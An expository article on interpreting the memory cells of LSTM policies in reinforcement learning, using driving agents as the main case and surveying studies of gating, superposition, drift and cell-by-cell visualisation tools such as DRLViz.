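# Explaining the memory cells of LSTM policies in reinforcement learning, with driving agents as the main case

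## How an LSTM policy remembers, and which driving agents use one

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, usually called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and adjusts itself so that later actions earn more. The product of training is a policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning framework for Autonomous Driving*, an early proposal for applying the method to cars, state the usual goal: find the policy π that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards,

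$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where r_t is the reward at time step t and the discount γ, a number slightly below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

Many policies have a memory, commonly a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. The memory is a list of numbers, often 256 of them, that the network updates at every time step. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning, so an engineer who wants to know why a trained driving agent braked may have to work out what they represented at that moment, which is the problem of explaining memory cells.

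A memory helps when the current observation leaves out facts that matter for the decision, a condition known as partial observability. This is common in driving. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, point out that a driver does not know the goals of other road users, often has only a rough idea of their position and speed, and cannot see through obstacles. The best action then depends on the history of observations, not just the latest one. *Composing Meta-Policies for Autonomous Driving Using Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a recurrent driving policy for this reason, built with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) also used GRU policies, which had 32 recurrent units and learned from human driving. It argued that two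 moments can look alike to the sensors but call for different actions, and that a policy can use past observations to tell them apart.

Suppose a car approaches a van parked at the kerb, and a cyclist disappears behind the van. For the next two seconds the sensors detect only the van and an empty road, just as they would if there were no cyclist, but the car must still allow for the cyclist riding out in front of it. A policy that reads only the current observation cannot distinguish this van from one with no cyclist behind it, but a recurrent policy can, because it carries a memory vector from one time step to the next.

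*Long-Term Occupancy Grid Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes an LSTM network that predicted which patches of ground around a car would be occupied but did not choose actions. In one test scene, a vehicle was visible, with a speed estimate, 0.6 seconds before the present. By the present, only a grey silhouette remained and the speed estimate was gone. The network still predicted the vehicle's movement, using information retained in its internal state. It did this more easily when the input kept at least a sparse silhouette, so it did not rely on memory alone.

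### One time step inside the memory

An LSTM consists of cells, each of which stores one number. Together the stored numbers form the cell state, c_t. The rest of the policy never reads the cell state directly. It receives the hidden state, h_t, which is a filtered copy. Three sets of gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1, control the traffic: the input gate scales what the network writes, the forget gate scales what it keeps, and the output gate scales what it shows. In the standard form, given for instance in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), the equations are

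$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_c[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c) && \text{(candidate value)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{(cell state)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(hidden state)}
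\end{aligned}
$$

Here x_t is the current observation, normally after some earlier layers have compressed it, and [h_{t−1}, x_t] is the previous hidden state and the observation joined end to end. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell.

At each time step, the network combines the observation with the hidden state from the previous step and computes four numbers for every cell, which are the three gate values and a candidate value to store. It multiplies the cell's old content by the forget gate and the candidate by the input gate, then adds the two products to get the new content. It squashes the new content into a fixed range, multiplies it by the output gate, and passes the result to the layers that choose the action and to its own next time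 step.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one cell tracks the cyclist. It starts at 0. While the cyclist is in view, the input gate opens to 0.9 and the candidate is 0.8, so the cell takes the value 0.72. Then the van hides the cyclist, the input gate closes to nearly 0, and the forget gate sits at 0.98. At ten time steps per second, two seconds of occlusion multiply the stored value by 0.98 twenty times, which leaves about 0.48. If the forget gate were at 0.9, only about 0.09 would remain. Small differences in the forget gate thus determine whether a memory lasts for a moment or for the whole manoeuvre. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the limiting case, in which a cell with its forget gate at 1 and its input gate at 0 keeps its value forever.

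The original LSTM had no forget gate. According to *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015), each cell carried its old value forward with a fixed weight of 1 until Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000. The output gate was there from the start and lets a cell keep information that is irrelevant now but may matter later. In the example, an output gate of 0.05 would let through about 0.02, too little to affect the steering much, while a gate of 0.9 would let through about 0.40.

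In the equations above, the gates depend on h_{t−1} but not directly on c_{t−1}, so a cell's content affects neither the action nor the other cells while its output gate is shut. The car may therefore carry a record of the cyclist that does not show in its behaviour. The variant in *LSTM* (2015) has extra "peephole" connections through which the gates also receive the cell state directly, so it matters which version a study examined.

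### How reward trains the memory

The LSTM equations don't specify what the cells should store, so in reinforcement learning the policy learns this indirectly from the reward. Most of the recent driving agents use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that alternates between recording what happens while the current policy drives and learning from that record. A second output of the network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. If an action led to more reward than this estimate, the algorithm changes the weights to make the action more likely in that situation, and if it led to less, the algorithm makes the action less likely.

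With a recurrent policy, "that situation" includes the memory. The learning algorithm uses backpropagation through time, which unrolls the network into a sequence of copies, one for each time step, all sharing the same weights, and applies the chain rule of calculus from the last copy back to the first. Say the car sometimes hits the hidden cyclist, for a reward of −1, and sometimes happens to brake. To make braking more likely, the algorithm traces the probability of braking back through the hidden state and the cell state to the input gate at the moment when the cyclist was still visible. If opening that gate a little wider would have raised the probability, the update shifts the weights toward opening it wider.

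How much of this signal survives the journey depends on the forget gate. Along the direct path from cell to cell, and leaving aside the second path that runs through the hidden state and the gates, the effect of an earlier cell state on a later one is

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-k}} = f_t \odot f_{t-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{t-k+1}$$

which is the same product that governed the fading of the memory. At 0.98 per step, two thirds of the signal reaches back over twenty steps. At 0.5 per step, about a millionth does. A plain recurrent network has no such protected path, and its training signal tends to vanish over long intervals, the weakness that the LSTM's designers set out to cure.

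Nothing in the training procedure refers specifically to cyclists. The policy could learn a cell that encodes "cyclist behind the van", a cell that encodes "something on the right, slow down", or a pattern over forty cells that delays acceleration for two seconds. All three could earn the same reward, and the algorithm does not favor any of them.

Training also limits how far back the learning signal can reach, because programmers cut the chain of copies after a fixed number of steps to save computation. In PufferLib, the software library that several of the agents below are built on, this setting is the sequence length for backpropagation. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) collect experience in stretches of 32 steps of 0.1 seconds each, so the learning signal in their agent can reach back 3.2 seconds at most.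 If a cyclist stayed out of sight for five seconds, no single update would connect the sighting with the braking. The agent could still remember the cyclist for that long, but only if gates that it learned over shorter intervals happened to keep holding the value.

*Reinforcement Learning control strategies for Electric Vehicles and Renewable energy sources* (2024) describes a recurrent PPO that starts the cell state and hidden state at zero, resets them when an episode ends, and stores them at every step so that training can reconstruct them. In SB3 Contrib's *Recurrent PPO*, a widely available implementation, users must pass both states back to the policy at each step, according to its documentation. This is convenient for interpretation because the memory is an ordinary array of numbers that a researcher can log, inspect or overwrite whenever the car is running.

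### Driving agents with and without a recurrent memory

Recurrent driving agents go back a decade. El Sallab and colleagues included a recurrent stage in their framework to handle occluded objects, and tested the framework in a racing simulator. *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2021) used an LSTM to handle unreliable observations of pedestrians and other objects. The agent in *Dealing with uncertainty* (2023) learned to steer from images processed by three convolutional layers and then an LSTM. These systems were small, and later ones have learned from far more simulated driving.

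Simulation has become faster. PufferDrive is an open-source driving simulator from the Emerge Lab at New York University and the company Puffer.ai. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports training at 300,000 steps per second on a single graphics processor. Agents learn by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars and learn from encountering each other. Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide* describes a standard network with three small encoders. One processes the car's own state, another each nearby road user, and the third each nearby piece of road. For each of the last two, the network keeps only the largest value in each dimension across all the objects, so their order does not matter. The guide lists an LSTM between the encoders and the outputs as optional, while *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen,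 2026) treats the version with a 256-cell LSTM as the default.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues use the same design, with a single LSTM layer that has 256 inputs and 256 cells. The layer's four weight matrices alone hold 4 × 256 × 512, or about 524,000, of the policy's 650,000 parameters, which is about four fifths. Training combines a reward with a penalty that keeps the policy close to a non-recurrent model of human driving. A baseline trained without the penalty received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. In tests among replayed human traffic, the baseline caused collisions in 2.1% of cases, and the version anchored to 30 minutes of human driving did so in 0.7%.

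In an August 2026 study, Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu compared an LSTM policy with a policy that has no memory. The team eventually wants to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia, and trained both policies on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. The first policy is the PufferDrive default, which combines a set encoder with an LSTM and has 596,000 parameters. The second is a Transformer, a network that relates all the observed objects to one another through attention. It has 638,000 parameters and receives only the current observation. Each policy trained for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. In that time, the faster LSTM policy trained on 630 years of simulated driving and the Transformer on 57.

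The team then tested both on CARLA, a simulator with set routes, and on Waymax, which replays recorded traffic scenes. They compared the results with those of Gigaflow, a self-play system from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple. Gigaflow's policy is feed-forward, so each decision depends only on the current observation.

| | LSTM policy | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory between steps | yes | no | no |
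| Parameters | 596,000 | 638,000 | about 6 million |
| Simulated driving in training | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, driving score (of 100) | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV routes, driving score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 routes, driving score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, collision rate | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

The two Tartu policies, an LSTM with a memory and a Transformer without one, tied on the first set of CARLA routes. The LSTM policy completed less of the route on average, 56% against the Transformer's 84%, but lost less of its score to infraction penalties. It ran red lights at a lower rate than the Transformer but collided and left the road at a higher rate. Gigaflow, which has no memory, beat both by a wide margin.

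These results do not isolate the effect of memory. The two Tartu policies differ not only in recurrence but also in their encoders and in how much driving they learned from. Gigaflow is ten times larger, trained for far longer, and learned on variants of CARLA's own maps, which the Tartu policies had never seen. Sisask and colleagues attribute much of the gap to causes that have little to do with memory. For example, their reward gave no incentive to stop at stop signs, and the Transformer sometimes used the oncoming lane to get round the line at a red light. Isolating the effect of memory would require training the same network with and without the LSTM on the same experience.

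These benchmarks may also not require much memory. Gigaflow's policy receives the positions and velocities of nearby road users as numbers, whereas a policy that saw only positions would have to remember earlier ones to work out speeds. The simulator also doesn't explicitly model occlusion. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that observations of this kind include road users whom no on-board camera could see, so the policy doesn't have to remember the cyclist behind the van. Having no memory even helped Gigaflow's policy in one way. It trained with red lights of at most ten seconds but also waits at much longer ones. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute this to the policy being reactive, presumably because a policy that cannot track how long it has waited cannot learn to expect green after ten seconds.

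Yin and colleagues removed the privileged view. Their agent, Alberti, learned by self-play over about 35 million km of driving, using rendered camera images in which walls and vehicles hide things. Yet the backbone that processes these images is feed-forward, with no LSTM. Alberti slows down where its line of sight ends and speeds up again once the road ahead is clear. With this general caution, an agent would protect many hidden cyclists without any record of them, but it would treat every parked van alike. Recurrent memory is one of several designs for driving under partial observability. It can be decisive, since a racing agent for the game Gran Turismo 7 could not overtake without its memory, but no comparison above measures what it contributes to city driving.

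It is therefore unclear what the Tartu policy uses its 256 cells for. They probably don't track hidden cyclists, because Sisask and colleagues assumed perfect observation in training and name the lack of occlusion as a fundamental limitation. But the policy was not given each simulated car's tyre friction or its steering and acceleration gains, which varied by up to 10% above or below normal. If a car keeps turning slightly less than it should, its steering gain can be estimated over a few steps, and an LSTM could in principle store that estimate. Driving scores cannot show whether this one does, and the team's closer tests of traffic behaviour cover only the Transformer.

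## Why a single cell's value seldom has a clear meaning

Logging all 256 of the Tartu policy's cell values at every time step would probably explain very little about what the policy does with its memory. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), which studied policies for Atari games among other tasks, attributes the difficulty to memory vectors that are high-dimensional and continuous and that change through complex gating. Some causes of the difficulty follow from the LSTM equations and so hold for every LSTM, while the evidence for others comes from particular networks, few of which were trained to drive.

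### One value, many histories

The cell equation builds the new content from the old, and the old content came from the same equation one step earlier. Substituting backwards to the start of the episode, when the cell stood at zero, turns the equation into a sum. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, use this unrolled form, which in the notation above is

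$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \Big( i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k \Big) \odot g_j$$

Each term is what remains of one past write. The network wrote i_j ⊙ g_j at step j, and the product of forget gates is the fraction that has survived since. Every forget gate is below 1, so a write's contribution shrinks with age. The cell stores only the sum of these terms.

Different series of writes can leave the same value in a cell, as arithmetic alone shows. At ten steps per second and a forget gate of 0.98, a write halves in about 34 steps, or 3.4 seconds. A cell that reads 0.5 may have received a write of 0.5 just now, a write of nearly 1.0 about 3.4 seconds ago and nothing since, or a write of 0.4 then and another of 0.3 now. If the cell tracks a cyclist behind a van, an engineer who looks only at this cell cannot tell a weak, fresh sighting from a strong, old one. In a real network the forget gate also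 varies from step to step, so the engineer cannot use a fixed rate of decay to date a write.

The memory as a whole may still be unambiguous. Suppose a second cell receives the same write but has a forget gate of 0.90. After ten steps the first cell holds about 2.3 times as much as the second, and the ratio keeps growing, so the time since the sighting can be worked out from the two values together but not from either one alone.

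The candidate g_j also depends on the previous hidden state, so each term in the sum already carries some history. Levy and colleagues tested how much this matters in LSTMs for four language tasks, none involving reinforcement learning. Replacing the candidate with a function of the current input alone caused almost no loss in performance. In one language-modelling test, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) even fell from 83.9 to 80.5, whereas removing the gates raised it to 140.9. At least in those networks, performance depended mainly on the gated sum.

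A network can also store several facts in the same numbers at different scales. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. In the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, the gates closed gradually over the sequence, so each symbol entered the memory at a smaller scale than the one before. To test this interpretation, the team added the difference between two symbols' vectors to the memory, scaled for a chosen position. The network then produced the correctly altered sequence 83% of the time with 48 units and 87% with 64. Interventions that assumed a separate set of directions for each position almost never worked. In such a network, a unit's value combines contributions from the whole sequence, and that value alone does not show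 what each symbol contributed.

### Hidden content and changing effects

The output gate filters what the rest of the policy receives, so the hidden state can jump while the stored content stays the same. *DRLViz* (2019), a visualisation tool for navigation agents trained by reinforcement learning, plots hidden states over an episode, and many of their elements change drastically from one time step to the next. The hidden state alone doesn't show whether the memory changed or a gate opened.

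The clearest case of delayed release comes from a language model. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examined an LSTM trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. In a sentence such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the network has to keep the singular of "boy" past the plural "cars" until it predicts the verb. It relied mainly on two cells for this, one for singular subjects and one for plural. The input gate opened at the subject, the forget gate preserved the value, and the output gate released it in time for the verb.

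Not every cell behaves like this. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) found no cell in its text LSTMs that the output gate consistently revealed or consistently blocked, so one cannot sort cells into visible and private ones. When Levy and colleagues also removed the output gate from their simplified LSTM, its translation score rose slightly, from 37.84 to 38.36. The equations allow an LSTM to hide content, and the language studies show that some do, but a given task may not require it. Whether driving policies hide content this way is an open question.

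A cell's effect also depends on the other cells. In a layer of 256 cells, each hidden value enters 1,024 weighted sums at the next step, because every cell has three gates and one candidate. Each sum also includes all the other hidden values and the observation, and each gate applies the σ function to its sum. The slope of σ is 0.25 where the sum is 0 but only about 0.018 where it is −4, so the same small change in one cell can move a gate about fourteen times as much in one situation as in another. If raising a cell's value makes the car brake in one scene, it may have no effect or the opposite effect in the next.

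An LSTM's wiring makes each cell depend on others, but the strength of this dependence varies. Lakretz and colleagues found a cell that tracked sentence structure and had strong connections to the two number cells. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) studied the same language model in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* and identified a group of "controller" units that connect densely to one another and project strongly to the rest of the network. A cell of this kind in a driving policy might not stand for anything on the road, since its value would mainly regulate how long other cells keep theirs. Levy and colleagues, however, removed the hidden state from both the gates and the candidates and saw only a modest loss. Perplexity in a larger language model rose from 78.8 to 82.9, and accuracy on one measure of sentence parsing fell from 90.60% to 90.53%.

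### One quantity in many cells, several quantities in one

A cell often has no content of its own and instead carries the same quantity as many others. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained LSTM agents to watch a cloud of noisy dots and report whether they drifted left or right. A correct answer earned +1, an answer outside the viewing period earned −0.1, and everything else earned 0. Since single frames are unreliable, a good agent has to add up evidence over time. About 73% of the LSTM units showed this build-up, with a slope that depended on the strength of the motion, so most of the memory held the same running total.

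In larger networks, each cell tends to contribute less. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs of 32 to 320 cells on four datasets. They measured how isolated cells responded to test signals and found that the response amplitude per cell fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of cells. In their 128-cell network for protein structure, removing any single cell did about the same damage as removing any other. In their network for carbon dioxide levels, however, some cells mattered much more than the rest.

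Conversely, one unit can serve several quantities. *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) studied recurrent networks that keep several running totals at once, and found that each neuron took part in more than one. Nothing in the training favoured such mixing. The paper's explanation is that mixed solutions far outnumber pure ones when the inputs and outputs impose no structure, so training is much more likely to arrive at a mixed one.

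One might suspect that the cells are merely the wrong axes, and that any other set would do as well. In a purely linear recurrent network this is true. If R is a rotation, the network can store Rh in place of h, with its weights adjusted to match, and produce exactly the same outputs. An LSTM does not have this freedom, because its gates and its tanh act on each cell separately. Take two cells with contents a and b, and a time step at which the forget gates keep a and erase b. Now suppose the network stored the mixtures

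$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

After the step, the first mixture must equal a/√2, which is (u + v)/2. This value depends on v, so a gate that only multiplies u cannot produce it. The changes that always preserve an LSTM's behaviour are much more limited. One can renumber the cells, or flip the sign of a cell's content and of the weights attached to it, since tanh(−c) = −tanh(c).

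For feedforward tanh networks, *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) recounts a theorem by Fefferman that, under certain conditions on the weights, two networks computing the same function can differ only in these two ways. The theorem does not cover LSTMs. An experiment, also on feedforward networks, is consistent with the theorem. When *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) applied random rotations inside trained networks, the error grew about as much as if the layers up to that point had learned nothing. Yet the neurons of separately trained networks did not line up.

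The individual cells are therefore special axes, but this does not mean that each one represents a concept. The layers that read the memory compute weighted sums, so they can read a quantity stored as 0.6 times cell 3 plus 0.8 times cell 9 just as easily as one stored in cell 3 alone. Separate gating matters only when cells need to keep, write or release their contents at different times. If two cells have the same gate values throughout and hold small numbers, where tanh is nearly linear (tanh 0.3 is 0.29), mixing them changes almost nothing. The equations thus favour separate cells for quantities that need different timing, but barely constrain how a group of similarly gated cells encodes its contents.

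The larger GRUs of Csordás and colleagues fit this account. With 1,024 units, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions in the sequence, so each position had its own block of units. To exchange one symbol, the researchers still had to replace a whole subspace rather than a single unit. With 256 units, replacing the part of memory thought to hold a single symbol worked in only 18% of tests, but replacing the part that held a pair of neighbouring symbols worked in 97%. The network had organised its memory around pairs, which an engineer listing things to look for might well have left out.

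Lakretz and colleagues found that one network stored the subject's grammatical number both in a dedicated cell and across other cells. When they silenced the cell for singular subjects, accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun dropped from 87.2% to 54.2%, close to guessing. In simple sentences, silencing any one cell did little harm. A linear model could still recover the subject's number from the remaining cells for several words, until the next noun displaced it. Plausibly, a dedicated cell was useful only in the long-distance task because only that task required a special gating schedule.

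Networks may also mix features because they have too few neurons to give each feature its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks to compress a long list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. With a slight nonlinearity, the networks could represent more features than they had neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This arrangement, called superposition, works when the features rarely occur together, because overlapping features interfere only when both are active.

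Crowding is worse in a memory because it has to hold each feature for a while. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, trained small recurrent networks to repeat their input after a delay of k steps. The network must keep the current input separate from those of the previous k steps, so each signal takes up k + 1 directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general count as d(k + 1) distinct entries for d signals. By this count, a linear memory of 256 units could replay only seven signals without overlap at a delay of 32 steps. When Sharma and colleagues gave a two-unit network five signals of unequal importance, it kept three at a delay of one step and only the most important at long delays.

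Overlap can produce false memories. If the directions for two past inputs add up to the direction for a third, the memory looks as though the third had occurred. Sharma and colleagues call this composition interference. In a driving policy, a parked van seen one second ago and a cyclist seen three seconds ago could together resemble a pedestrian. This example is conjecture, since Sharma and colleagues studied plain recurrent networks, mostly with two units, and a driving policy may need only a few lasting facts, not a replay of everything it saw. Nobody knows how much stored inputs overlap in the 256 cells of the Tartu policy.

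A network's memory can also be orderly even when its cells can't be read individually. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) studied networks that repeatedly output a stored sequence. It found that the sequence's items were superposed in the hidden state and that a suitable change of axes separated them. Some reinforcement-learning agents have partly readable cells. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning under Mixed Observability* (2022), a simulated ant had to remember whether "heaven" lay to the left or the right. Although this fact had only two possible values, several cells of the ant's LSTM took visibly different values over time depending on which side it had observed.

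### Stored values drift

A cell's value can drift even when the fact it stores has not changed. The σ function never quite reaches 0 or 1, so the forget gate always removes a little of the content and the input gate always lets a little in. Suppose this leak through the input gate adds 0.01 per step and the forget gate is 0.98. The content then moves toward 0.01/(1 − 0.98) = 0.5, wherever it started. The cyclist's cell falls from 0.72 to about 0.53 after ten seconds. In an episode without a cyclist, the same cell starts at 0 and climbs to about 0.43 in that time. A threshold of 0.6 would separate the two cases at first but miss the cyclist later.

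Without a forget gate, the same leak would add 1.0 every ten seconds. The tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019) gives such growth as the reason for introducing the gate, since resetting the memory by hand is impractical when the input has no clear end. Drift follows from the equations, but its speed depends on the trained gates. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* found many forget gates close to 1, so the values in those cells decay slowly.

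Information can also move from cell to cell. In the linear networks of Sharma and colleagues, each time step multiplies the memory by the same matrix, which rotates and shrinks the trace of every past input. A unit may then respond positively to an event one step old and negatively to the same event three steps later. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) found that recalling two inputs reshaped their representation in recurrent networks that had stored them in sequence. In an LSTM, the forget gate scales each cell separately, so the direct path through it cannot rotate the memory, but the path through the hidden state can do so by writing one cell's content into others. How much this happens in LSTM driving policies is unknown.

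### What the reward leaves open

Policies that act identically earn the same reward, whatever their memories contain. Renumbering the 256 cells gives an enormous number of such policies, and flipping the signs of the cells' values multiplies that number by 2^256. Cell 17 in one training run therefore has no particular relation to cell 17 in the next. This is provable, and it would be harmless if runs differed only in the order and signs of their cells.

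Experiments on small networks show that networks that solve the same task can also differ in mechanism. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) analysed linear networks that must reproduce a number after a delay. The best solution holds the number in one persistent direction if the weights have to be small, but if the activity has to be small, it passes the number through a long chain of directions and amplifies it just before it is due. An engineer looking for a cell that holds a steady value would find something like it in the first network and nothing like it in the second, though both give the right answer. Ordinary training favoured the persistent solution.

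Other researchers have found comparable variety in trained nonlinear networks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised networks for resembling the usual solution to a task in which they add up evidence from one of two sources, and the networks learned to solve it with oscillations instead of steady states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained on the same task with the same loss function developed several different internal structures, though one feature largely persisted between runs. It recommends checking any finding across many training runs. These networks all learned from explicit targets, which constrain a network more tightly than a reward does, so reinforcement learning should produce at least as much variety.

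Knowing what an agent had to remember in training is a useful guide to what its memory might hold, even if it cannot identify the cells. The build-up of evidence that Wispinski and colleagues observed appeared in agents with different random starting weights, although they were not explicitly rewarded for it. It did depend on the training environment. Agents trained only on noiseless dots failed, on average, to beat the 80.3% accuracy attainable from a single time step of motion, presumably because one time step had always been enough in training.

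### Correlations in a closed loop

The obvious way to find out what a cell stores is to record many episodes and look for the quantity its value follows most closely. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) did this for agents that had learned Capture the Flag, searching 100 recorded episodes for the neuron most selective for a given feature of the game.

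In driving, such a search runs into a problem that follows from the set-up, though no driving study has yet measured its size. The policy's action changes what the car observes next, and the new observation changes the memory, so the stored past, the visible scene and the car's own behaviour vary together. Suppose a car passes a van 100 times, with a cyclist hidden behind the van in half the cases. The car slows down in 45 of the 50 passes with a cyclist and in 5 of the 50 without. A cell that only tracks the car's current speed would then correctly indicate whether a cyclist is there in 90 of the 100 passes, although it stores nothing about cyclists.

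The car can even store information outside its memory cells, in its own speed. If it brakes when it sees the cyclist, the next observation includes its low speed. A policy that has learned to stay slow behind vans once it is slow then doesn't need to remember why it braked. Parked vans, cyclists and low speed limits are also correlated, because they tend to occur on the same city streets.

Comparing a cell's values at the same position rules out position as the reason they differ, but other explanations remain. *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks on a memory dependent maze navigation task* (2020) compared the activity of LSTM units along one corridor before left turns and before right turns. A difference between the two could reflect either a remembered cue or the turn the agent was about to make.

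Language researchers have better controls, because a sentence does not change in response to the network. Lakretz and colleagues tested whether cells tracked grammatical depth, which normally increases with a word's position in the sentence. They selected examples that covered all combinations of depth and position evenly, so that the two were not correlated. For the van, this would mean including equal numbers of slow and fast passes, both with and without a cyclist.

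Chien and colleagues isolated memory more directly. They fed their LSTM the same text after different beginnings, so any remaining difference in its activity had to come from the past. About 70% of the units lost the difference in under three words, and only about 13% retained it for more than seven. For a driving policy, a researcher could record one history with a cyclist and another without, feed each to a separate copy of the policy, and then give both copies the same recorded observations of the van. If each copy drove its own car instead, one might brake and the two views would diverge. A difference that persists after the switch to the shared observations would prove that the memory retains something from before it. That something might still be a trace of the braking rather than the cyclist, unless the car did the same thing in both histories.

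## Examining cells one at a time

Despite these difficulties, a few cells in trained LSTMs can be interpreted. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei found some in their 2015 study *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character of a text, such as *War and Peace* or the source code of the Linux kernel, and then coloured each character by the value of one cell. One cell was on inside quotation marks and off outside them. Another changed steadily along each line, indicating roughly how soon the line would end. The quotation cell kept working in passages longer than the span over which training could carry errors back. However, a large share of the cells tracked nothing the researchers could identify.

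The result encouraged others to examine a network's memory one cell at a time, but text is a favourable case for this method. Quotation marks are visible in the input, so anyone can check the cell against the text character by character. The network also has to remember for a long time that it is inside a quotation, which favours a cell with its own gating schedule. In a driving agent, the interesting memory contents are facts that the current frame does not show, and an engineer has to guess what they might be before checking any cell against them.

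### Watching an agent's memory

The visualisation tool *DRLViz* applies the idea to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent walks through a room in the video game Doom and must collect four items in a fixed order: a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere. A correct item earns +0.5, and a wrong one ends the episode with −0.25. Because the agent sees only a 90-degree view, it has to remember what it has seen and collected. Its memory is a GRU with 128 units rather than an LSTM. The agent learned by advantage actor-critic, which uses a critic much as PPO does.

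The tool draws the memory as a heat map with one row for each unit and one column for each time step, up to 525 steps. Negative values are blue and positive values are orange. Timelines below the map show facts from the simulator, such as whether an item is in view. Users can drag a timeline over the memory to look for rows that change at the same moments as the timeline.

Since 128 rows are too many to inspect by eye, users can sort them. Two of the sorting criteria for a unit i are

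$$A_i = \sum_{t} |h_{t,i}| \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_i = \sum_{t} |h_{t+1,i} - h_{t,i}|$$

The first criterion, A, ranks units with large values highest, and the second ranks units that change a lot highest. Users can also sort by the least change, or by how much a unit's average during a chosen interval differs from its average in the rest of the episode. A unit stuck at 0.9 for the whole episode comes first by A, although it carries no information about what happened. Sorting by least change puts a flag that flips once, when the agent picks up an item, near the top, but it does the same for a unit that never changes.

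Three researchers from two laboratories each tried the tool for 35 minutes. The first, who had built the agent and helped design the tool, found two units that were active while the agent searched for the last item and mostly inactive before then. This researcher interpreted them as flags for "health pack collected", but the units became active four steps before the agent reached the health pack, so they may have indicated that the agent was approaching it instead. The second researcher found a unit that became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent had collected both the health pack and the red armour. This unit looked like a flag for "health pack seen".

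The third expert had to revise the reading of one unit twice. The unit was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on, which suggested "green armour seen". The first episode had begun with the red armour in view. A second episode began with no armour in view and the unit grey, close to zero, so the expert changed the reading to "some armour seen". In a third episode, the unit stayed orange after the agent had collected the green armour, so the expert added "green armour collected". More episodes might have changed the reading again.

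These readings cover at most four of the 128 units, or about 3%. *DRLViz* treats them as hints for forming hypotheses, to be tested elsewhere with statistics. In one case, the first expert saw the agent enter the same dead end twice and concluded that it had not stored the dead end in memory. But the agent may have stored it without that memory influencing its choice of direction.

The researchers also tested how much of its memory an agent needs. In an easier Doom task, where an agent with 512 memory units collects health packs to survive, they set half of the units to zero and kept the half with the largest A. Over 100 episodes, the agent survived 494 steps on average, against 504 with its full memory, and collected 37.9 health packs, against 37.6. About 256 units were therefore unnecessary in this task. These results do not show that A identifies the important units, because they include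 no comparison with an agent that keeps a random half.

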